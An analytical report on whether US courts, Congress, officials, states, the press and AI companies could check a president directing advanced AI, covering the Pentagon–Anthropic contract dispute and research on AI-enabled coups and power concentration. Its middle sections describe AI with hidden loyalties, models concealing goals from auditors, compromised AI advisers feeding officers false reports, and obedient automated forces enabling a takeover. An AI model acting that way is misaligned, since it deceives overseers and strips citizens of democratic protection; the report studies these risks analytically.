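# Would US Institutions Constrain a President Directing Advanced AI?

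## What limits a US president, and where would advanced AI come in?

The president of the United States heads the executive branch, which includes fifteen cabinet departments, many smaller agencies and the armed forces. Below, "the executive" means the president and everything under presidential direction. "Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the software agents that run on them. The executive has been using advanced AI since 2024, for office work, intelligence analysis and, in 2026, a war with Iran. A few private American companies build the models. Whether anyone could stop a president who used them for unlawful ends or to escape democratic control depends on constitutional arrangements that predate computers, and on who supplies the AI and on what terms.

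### Seven kinds of check

A check is a body or rule outside the president's own will that can expose, delay, stop or punish an act of the executive.

Federal courts can declare an act unlawful and order officials to stop it, but only if someone the act has injured knows about it and sues. Judges also have no force of their own. The marshals who carry out their orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

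Congress has the widest powers. It writes the laws, grants the money and can subpoena documents and testimony, and the Senate confirms senior officials. The House of Representatives can impeach a president by simple majority, and the Senate can then remove the president by a two-thirds vote. Nearly all of these powers require a majority willing to act. A single member can do much less, and a letter from one senator is not legally binding. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for the full text of the Pentagon's AI contracts within two weeks, and complained that the department had ignored earlier requests.

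Independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, are federal bodies whose leaders Congress tried to protect from dismissal at will. It usually did so through for-cause removal protection, a law that lets the president dismiss an official only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. These agencies rarely confront a president directly, but they hold powers over mergers, labor disputes or campaign finance that a president might otherwise use against opponents. Supporters of the unitary executive theory, who believe the Constitution puts all executive power under the president's control, object that these protections let people govern whom no elected official can dismiss. The Supreme Court sided with them in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, when it overruled the 1935 precedent behind such protections.

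Executive branch officials carry out nearly everything a president orders, which gives them the chance to refuse, resign or report what they have seen. Soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders. Large departments also have an inspector general, who audits and investigates the department and reports to both its head and Congress. The president can dismiss the most senior of these people.

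The states run their own police, courts and elections. They can sue the federal government, refuse to lend it their officers, and prosecute state crimes, which the president cannot pardon. But valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and a governor has little say over what happens on a classified military network.

The press can make an act known, which the other checks usually need first, but it cannot order anyone to do anything. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal records and sue when an agency withholds them. The Intercept, an investigative news site, brought such a suit over military AI. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported on the records it won, which concern the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

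Private companies have no constitutional role as a check. They matter because they own something the executive wants, and can refuse to sell it, sell it with conditions, or go to court. They may see very little of how it is used after a sale. Anthropic can monitor the commercial version of its model Claude in real time and intervene if it detects harm. It can do neither with Claude Gov, the version it made for the government, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*.

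### What a check needs in order to work

A check on the president has an effect only if five conditions hold: the body responsible for it learns of the act, has legal power over it, is willing to use that power, and acts in time, and the executive then obeys. These conditions are this report's own framework, not a test that courts apply or an established theory. They help identify where a check fails, because a check that meets only four of them may achieve nothing.

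Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency, is a familiar test case. On June 17, 1972, police arrested five men who had broken into the Democratic National Committee's offices in the Watergate complex in Washington. The break-in was connected to Nixon's re-election committee, and Nixon and his aides worked to hide the connection.

Newspaper reporters and FBI agents learned a good deal within months. But the decisive fact, that Nixon had been recording his own conversations, came out only in July 1973, when Senate investigators questioned Alexander Butterfield, a former White House aide. The legal power to obtain the tapes was less secure than it looks in hindsight. Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who subpoenaed them, worked inside the Justice Department, and in October 1973 Nixon ordered his dismissal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, but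 the third in line carried out the order. Public anger then forced the appointment of a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who took the matter to the Supreme Court and won 8–0 in July 1974.

Congress was also slow to become willing to act against Nixon. The House committee that approved articles of impeachment that month had a Democratic majority, and some Republicans voted with it. Nixon lost most of his remaining support in the Senate only after the tapes showed that he had tried to use the CIA to halt the FBI's inquiry. He obeyed the Supreme Court and handed over the recordings, although the justices had no means of seizing them.

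The result is much worse on timing. Nixon resigned on August 9, 1974, almost 26 months after the arrests. If the cover-up was meant to last until the November 1972 election, it succeeded, and Nixon won re-election with 49 of the 50 states.

No single body met all five conditions, so the checks depended on one another. Reporters uncovered information but had no power to compel anyone. The Supreme Court had that power, but could use it only because a prosecutor brought it a case about evidence that a Senate committee had found. The checks also depended on luck, since few presidents tape themselves. Watergate may therefore make the checks look more reliable than they are, especially since we can't compare it with abuses that nobody discovered.

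### Three ways to get advanced AI

The US government ordinarily gets advanced AI by buying it from private companies. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models, the most advanced kind, on classified government networks, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American companies each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department (which the administration also calls the Department of War).

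The terms of a government AI contract matter as much as its price. A developer may insist on usage restrictions, which are contractual or built-in limits on what its model may do for the customer. The Pentagon prefers an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use the model for anything the law permits. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model that declines some requests limits its user even when the contract permits those requests, so a buyer who wants to avoid such limits has to negotiate over the model's training as well as the contract's wording.

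Some restrictions may survive. In July 2026, OpenAI published principles under which its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon insists on all lawful uses, and how the limits fit with that position depends on the contract language. Warren said that month that Congress had not seen that language.

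The president can also use legal compulsion, since the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets him direct private industry to serve national defense. The Biden administration used the Act to make AI developers report their safety tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In February 2026 Hegseth went further and said he might invoke it to obtain Claude Gov without restrictions. When Anthropic refused his terms, the administration instead cut the company off by designating it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' government work.

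The executive can also compel a company to withhold a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), and the department lifted the controls on June 30. The power to decide who else may have a model is almost as useful to a government as the power to take one. By October the administration had moved to a broader, unpublished framework for new models, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called a licensing system in all but name.

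Finally, the government could build its own advanced AI. It has laboratories and supercomputers, and the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which a contractor discusses in ChinaTalk's *The Manhattan Project, Take Two*, applies AI to scientific research. That falls well short of training a rival to the leading commercial models. If the executive did train one, AI companies would no longer be a check, because it would not need an outside supplier that could refuse or attach conditions. The Pentagon's stated plan, however, is to keep using outside vendors. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that he wanted several vendors, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

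### Who holds the leading models, and who serves classified networks

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had the leading AI models in mid-November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Fable on that index and level with it on another, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*.

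The list of suppliers to classified networks is longer and does not include the leader. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 1, 2026, names eight: SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover the Pentagon's Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026) explains that Level 6 holds information classified up to secret and Level 7 holds highly restricted data.

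The eight companies offer fewer choices of model than their number suggests. NVIDIA mainly makes chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly sell cloud computing. Reflection develops models but had not released one to the public when Warren wrote in July. An agreement to deploy a model is also weaker evidence than actual use. In the clearest report of use, Michael said that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were running by September on Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence.

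Even officials' accounts of which model is in use can mislead. Michael said in September that the Maven work had moved off Anthropic "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC in October that Claude had still been in use the previous week, embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, reprinted by MyJoyOnline). The Pentagon did not announce that it had stopped using Anthropic's products until the BBC asked.

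A contract also does not give every official the best available AI. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, had 1.3 million users within five months, and the department claims that those users deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. But one official told Vincent that he could not build agents on the platform at all, and that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems.

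### Four uses that would test the checks

Surveillance is the use of AI that people most often fear, because AI can read and connect far more records than human analysts can. Federal agencies' use of these models for intelligence work is well documented. The BBC's sources described Claude as critical for sorting vast quantities of information. DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) that parts of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had access to Mythos 5 until June. These reports don't establish that the government uses the models against Americans. Warren states in her letter that the Defense Department regularly acquires commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. She asks whether the department analyzes them with AI but offers no evidence that it does.

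The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that the US military was using Anthropic products in its operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The BBC's sources described AI gathering and analyzing information for people, which is different from a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own.

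Automated administration means giving software the routine decisions that officials used to make. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot program in which AI helps manage the classification of its sensitive information, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The department says its current procedures are outdated and endanger its mission, and critics of secrecy have long complained of overclassification. But classification also determines what the press, the courts and much of Congress can find out. A system that classified too much would weaken the first of the five conditions for every check at once, even if no one ordered a cover-up.

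Persuasion would mean using AI to shape what citizens believe, for instance through messages written for each recipient. The military agreements are not an example of this, since the purposes the War Department gives for them are warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations. That is little evidence about other agencies, and ordinary commercial tools would be enough for much of the persuasion.

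### Lawful, harmful, stoppable

Arguments about all four uses tend to conflate three questions: whether an act is lawful, whether it is harmful, and whether anyone could stop it. The answer to one does not settle the others. No law prohibits the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons in warfare, as Warren concedes. Whether they would do harm is in dispute; Anthropic considers today's models too unreliable for the task. The main limit in place is the department's own directive, which requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the department can rewrite it. The opposite case, an unlawful act that does good and can be stopped, is more common than it sounds. If an agency launches a useful program without a required public notice, it has broken the law, and a court may well halt the program, leaving the people it served worse off.

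Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the limits on use depend almost entirely on what is lawful, and the executive's own lawyers decide that first. Defenders of strong presidential control consider this proper because voters elect the president, not the head of an AI company, and can vote the president's party out, and because Congress can change the law if it permits too much. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that companies should help inform such decisions and "not make them alone". The argument is persuasive where the law is clear and the use is public, but weaker on a classified network, where voters do not know what they are being asked to judge and a person with grounds to sue may never find out.

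## How could AI weaken checks that depend on people?

Officials and soldiers can check a president only because the president needs them to carry out orders. Their reluctance can stop an order before any judge sees it. If AI could do their work, a president would need fewer of them.

The fullest statement of this worry comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report uses "coup" broadly, to cover both military coups, in which officers take power by force or the threat of it, and executive coups, in which a sitting leader removes the limits on the office one by one. Executive coups matter more for the United States, because military coups are very rare in established democracies, while elected leaders have sometimes dismantled the checks on themselves. Davidson gave Venezuela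 and Hungary as examples in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The report makes no claim about how many leaders would attempt an executive coup.

Their argument starts from the old observation that even dictators depend on other people. They need troops to fight, clerks to run ministries, and workers to sustain the economy that funds the treasury. A ruler has to pay these people, persuade them or frighten them. Davidson thinks this limits what a ruler can openly aim for, since supporters need a justification they can rally behind. Sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence, because software and machines could replace the people. After a takeover, a ruler could keep replacing people until even the original allies were dispensable.

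The argument depends heavily on AI being "sufficiently advanced", by which the authors mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. They wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years.

### Three risk factors

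The simplest danger is AI that is loyal to the head of the institution using it, meaning that it follows that person's instructions even when they conflict with the law or the institution's purpose. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this by default; they expect close scrutiny of military systems and pressure to make government AI follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI even if they never consider a coup, and they have real authority to invoke. In one scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, a popular president deploys AI across the executive branch with only minimal checks on legality, despite resignations and an outcry in the press. In another, the armed forces rush to buy robots as tensions rise with a foreign power, and train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority.

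It is also hard to say what such a system should do instead, because people in a constitutional crisis disagree about which orders are lawful. Whoever determines how the software interprets the law gains power, whether that is a committee whose reading it follows or the people who trained it to form its own. Davidson told Filan that he could not be confident the Constitution's text, read line by line, forbids an automated force that obeys only the president, although he thinks its intention is clear enough. A believer in the unitary executive theory could reply that the Constitution intends obedience to an elected commander-in-chief.

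AI could weaken these checks even without weapons. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use in full because they lack staff. With cheap AI labor, a president could have every opponent's taxes and permits examined while leaving allies alone, and each case might look lawful on its own.

A hidden loyalty is harder to arrange. An AI system with one would appear to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think company executives are the most likely to try this because they control how models are made. A president, who can demand obedience openly and call it proper, has less need for secrecy. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal a goal, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. They worry more about later systems, whose makers may have far better AI than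 the auditors who inspect them.

Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities that everyone else lacks. It could arise because one company pulls far ahead, because the government centralizes development, or because senior officials reserve the best version for themselves on security grounds. The AI would help them with political maneuvering as much as with force, for example by finding gaps in legal safeguards or identifying which allies to court. Davidson was unsure that exclusive access would be enough for an executive coup, and thought a leader would mainly use it to get obedient AI installed elsewhere. Parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, so that month's export controls are a poor example of officials keeping a capability for themselves.

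Obedient AI mainly threatens willingness, one of the five conditions for a working check, because it removes people who might have been willing to act. Hidden loyalties and exclusive access make it harder for overseers to learn what is happening, and a large enough lead in capability may leave them no time to respond.

### Fewer people, fewer refusals

An unlawful order could be more likely to succeed if it needs fewer people's help. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person has a 2% chance of refusing, they decide independently, and a single refusal stops the order. The probability that all N people comply is then 0.98^N, which is 13% for 100 people and 82% for 10, even though each person is as likely to refuse in both cases.

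Both assumptions are doubtful. People in the same office read the same legal memo and look to one another, so their refusals are correlated. Suppose that nine orders in ten seem acceptable to everyone and nobody refuses them, while the tenth seems dubious to everyone and each person has a 20% chance of refusing it. The average refusal rate is still 2%. If a single refusal stops an order, orders would go through 90% of the time when they need 100 people and 91% of the time when they need 10, so automating the other 90 jobs would hardly change the outcome.

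One refusal may also not be enough to stop an order. Nixon went down the Justice Department's chain of command until he found someone who would dismiss Archibald Cox. The table shows the chance that an order goes through, including when five refusals are needed to stop it.

| Assumption | 100 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refusals, one is enough | 13% | 82% |
| Correlated refusals, one is enough | 90% | 91% |
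| Independent refusals, five needed | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Correlated refusals, five needed | 90% | 99.7% |

If one refusal is enough to stop an order, correlation between people's refusals weakens the check, because the refusals are concentrated on the same few orders. If stopping an order takes five refusals, correlation helps a large group, because people who refuse alone can't stop anything. The group then stops 10% of orders instead of 5%. A group of ten almost never produces five refusals, with or without correlation.

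Ninety copies of an AI model will mostly respond to an order the same way because they share the same training, so they add something closer to one potential refusal than to ninety. If the model refuses, all the work stops at once, which might be a stronger check than scattered human objections. But the executive could then ask for a retrained model or change suppliers. That may take a while, judging by how long Claude remained embedded in the Pentagon's Maven platform.

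Defenders of strong presidential control can use the same arithmetic. If 100 officials can each block a lawful policy, and each does so 2% of the time, an elected president's policy fails 87% of the time. The calculation is the same whether officials refuse out of conscience or to obstruct. Software that reliably carried out lawful orders, and only those, would give elections more influence over policy.

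*Seizing Power* (2014), a book on military coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, offers a different reason to doubt that counting people is the right approach. It treats coups as a coordination problem. As Davidson summarized it for Filan, soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side by guessing what the others will do. Plotters therefore try to convince people that they have already won. They may seize a radio station and broadcast a credible claim of victory, or gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait for someone to object. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can be enough for a coup, even if the rest prefer the old government, as long as they don't know that their colleagues do too.

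If Singh is right, a plotter never needed most of the army, and replacing soldiers would be less of a turning point than the calculation suggests. Service members' shared expectation that their colleagues will not break the law would then protect the United States more than the size of its forces does. AI could still undermine that protection. Davidson argued that if 10% of an automated force obeyed a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a crisis, the plotter would succeed. Davidson and colleagues add that a compromised AI adviser could give every officer who consulted it the same false report that the coup had broad support. However, Singh's theory is about people who guess at each other's intentions, whereas machines would stand by because of how someone designed them. A legislature could, in principle, decide that design in advance.

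### Concentration without a coup

A small group might also gain unchecked power without seizing it. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) observes that power is unequal but still fairly spread out, since no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns even 1%. She thinks advanced AI could change that, and in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi she described how it might happen gradually.

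Her account is partly economic. People have leverage over their rulers because they can work, strike and pay taxes. If AI did all the valuable work, a government could live off revenue from the AI sector and would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Political scientists call a similar problem in oil states the "resource curse". Rich people could also turn money into labor almost at once by running more copies of a model, without recruiting anyone who might refuse.

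AI could also make it harder for people to understand events. Hadshar expects the world to change so fast that nobody can follow it without AI to filter the news, and the filters may be biased or deliberately misleading. She worries more about journalists and judges than about the general public, because other checks depend more on what journalists and judges know. The loss of understanding and the loss of leverage reinforce each other, because people with less leverage find it harder to resist and people with poor information may not notice that they need to.

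In her scenario for the United States, elections continue, but small groups within the parties use biased AI to choose the candidates. Voters pick whoever offers the best state benefits, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment out of public view. A president might be one of the oligarchs or their client.

Hadshar accepts that the strongest objection is that almost everyone, including many of today's elites, would lose from this and so would resist. She replies that events may move too fast, that people may mistake a permanent shift for ordinary corruption, that wars or unemployment may distract them, and that huge returns on capital may buy off the people best placed to object. These are good reasons to think resistance could fail, but they don't show how likely that is. The comparison with oil states is also weaker for an established democracy. Norway was already a democracy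 when it found oil and has remained one. Hadshar also said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its December 2025 level.

### How the objections look in 2026

One objection is that AI systems are too unreliable to replace the people a president needs. Davidson partly agreed in 2025. He expected AI to learn political strategy later than coding or mathematics, because strategy has no quick automatic test of success. He was more impressed by AI's persuasiveness and cited an experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which AI posts did better than nearly all human ones. Filan pointed out that the University of Zurich researchers who ran it would probably never publish it, so it is weak evidence by itself.

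This objection has weakened most in the case of hacking. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks. It is therefore no longer plausible that AI has none of the capabilities that would give a small group an advantage. There is no comparable evidence that AI can replace an army or run a long political struggle against institutions that fight back.

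The unreliability of AI may also deter coup plotters. Filan suggested that anyone able to build AI with a hidden loyalty should worry that it had hidden aims of its own. Davidson conceded that a president who knew an AI system was untrustworthy would be unwise to give it weapons. But a president could wrongly believe that it was loyal, and the coup might succeed before the mistake became clear.

Institutions also adopt technology slowly. Davidson pointed out that real armed forces will run hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, with contractors and security staff looking for flaws. He offered this mainly as an obstacle to a coup by a company, which would have to work in secret. He and his co-authors expect a foreign rival or an emergency to speed up adoption by the executive. The events of 2026 have weakened the objection for desk work and intelligence, where the Pentagon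 now uses AI widely. But the 1.3 million people who use its GenAI.mil platform have not been replaced by AI, and an analyst who works faster with a chatbot can still refuse an order or report it.

Rival companies and open models, which anyone can download and run, spread capability more widely. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is much greater if a single project leads the field, but in November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were close together at the top. This is a strong objection to the concern about exclusive access, except for models that a company or the government holds back. For instance, Anthropic at first gave only selected partners access to Mythos so that they could strengthen their defenses. The objection is much weaker when the concern is obedient AI inside the government. As Davidson told Filan, opponents could use an equally good model for analysis and advice,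 but they could not install it on military robots that the government controls, and it would have no legal authority to act for an agency.

Some political scientists doubt that AI gives rulers as much control as they hope. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), which is about surveillance in authoritarian states rather than coups, argues that any system for predicting who is dangerous must either miss real opponents or accuse innocent people. If a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will find nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 others. Investigating every alert wastes resources and angers the public, while ignoring the alerts defeats the system's purpose.

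They say that better AI cannot remove this trade-off, but the arithmetic alone does not prove it. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms in that population of roughly a million, few enough for a police force to check. Their stronger arguments concern two problems that more computing power does not solve: people change their behavior once they know what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

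Anastasopoulos and Lian also grant that AI is good at identifying people whom the state already suspects. A president who wanted to harass known critics would need little more than that. Their example of Iran also lends some support to the coups report. AI cameras did not stop the uprising of January 2026, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. It still needed people who were willing to shoot, and Davidson and his co-authors fear that future rulers will not need such people.

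### Overseers can use AI too

AI could also strengthen the checks. A congressional committee with a small staff could use it to search millions of pages of records, and an inspector general could examine every payment under a contract instead of a sample. Automated work can leave a complete log, while a conversation between two officials may leave no record. Auditors can also test a model on thousands of hypothetical orders before anyone relies on it, which they can't do with a soldier. A president might find a model trained to refuse unlawful orders harder to get around than a human staff. Hadshar told Qureshi that she wants the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists to have the most capable models, so that the executive is not alone in having them.

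How much AI would help overseers depends on which condition of a check is missing. AI can help them learn of an act and respond sooner if they can get the records. It cannot read documents that the executive withholds, and the executive decides what goes into its own logs. AI also cannot make an official obey a court or give overseers new legal power, so a House minority still could not impeach anyone, even with the best model available.

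The benefit also depends on the system being independent of the executive. If a court or committee used a system that the executive had chosen or could alter, it might share the blind spots it was supposed to find. Even a trustworthy system would speed up a president more than a court or legislature. A president can act on AI advice the same afternoon, while a court has to hear both sides and a legislature has to assemble a majority. Hadshar's deeper worry is that institutions that evolved over centuries to work at human speed may not adapt to AI that works much faster.

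## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic tried to keep limits on what the Pentagon could do with its models, and the executive branch responded by trying to shut the company out of government work. One federal court has since ruled the response illegal and unconstitutional, but another has upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defense work.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

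Anthropic and the Pentagon had a good relationship at first. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out its history, most of which is undisputed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the July 2025 contract was to run for two years. Military users used Claude Gov under a policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

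In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for each refusal. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that "existing law was not written to address". A clause permitting any lawful use offers little protection if the law is out of date. A customer could answer the reliability argument with better testing, but the argument about surveillance law is a disagreement over policy, and there the Pentagon had a stronger case that the decision was not Anthropic's to make.

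Between December 4 and March 4, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. The emails stayed polite while the public argument grew sharper. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. That month, Amodei published a long essay on the danger of AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February.

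When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

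### Two posts and a letter

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct any commercial activity with the company. Taken literally, this would stop a firm that sold boots to the Army from buying Claude for its accounts department. Lin called this a secondary boycott, a ban that hurts its target by forbidding others to deal with it.

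Agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for federal employees, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything "ASAP", "[p]er POTUS". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, both independent agencies, also complied. The agencies acted on a social media post alone, and the order contains no sign that any of them first asked whether the president had good legal grounds.

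The Pentagon wrote its justification afterward. Michael completed a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

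### Why the Pentagon objected

The government's main argument is that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. If a supplier can prohibit something the law allows, it is making military policy without answering to voters, and this objection would hold even if the policy were wise. Another supplier might forbid the use of its model in a war it opposed, or in support of an ally whose government it disliked.

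Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, made a narrower version of this argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agreed that invoking national security cannot end judicial review and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over its lawful military uses.

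Michael's memo described a more immediate danger, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. As an example, he later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a conversation with a software vendor. Government lawyers added that in 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

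Before the February directives, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and the company worked with its partners to fix the CDC's problem. Still, a commander has good reason not to want to call a supplier during a battle, or to learn only then what a model will refuse to do.

Anthropic submitted evidence in the lawsuit that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, which contradicts the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. A deployed model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it.

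Government lawyers then said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They worried that Anthropic might deliver a future version of Claude with hidden flaws. That concern is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss behavior that a developer has deliberately concealed. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. The Pentagon's only remaining stated objection specific to Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

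### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two procurement laws at once. The laws define that term in different words. Lawfare, a site on national security law, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
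| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
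| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | The Pentagon won 2–1 on September 25 |

An adversary who subverts a system is an enemy who acts against its owner, usually in secret, but "any person" who "manipulates" a product may have no hostile purpose. A manufacturer that openly sells a truck with a speed limiter has, in a plain sense, manipulated how the truck runs, but nobody would call the manufacturer the buyer's adversary. Anthropic had restricted its product openly, so the outcome depended on whether the law required hostility.

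Both laws also require the secretary to find that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Section 4713 ordinarily gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but Hegseth used its exception for urgent national security needs.

### Lin's rulings for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from carrying out the two February directives and the § 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the parties later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

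In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. Amodei's public arguments about AI in war and surveillance met the first requirement, and the government did not contest the second.

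Lin relied largely on what officials had written to assess the government's motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Nobody in the government had raised a supply-chain risk until the negotiations became public, and the directives came one day after Amodei's statement.

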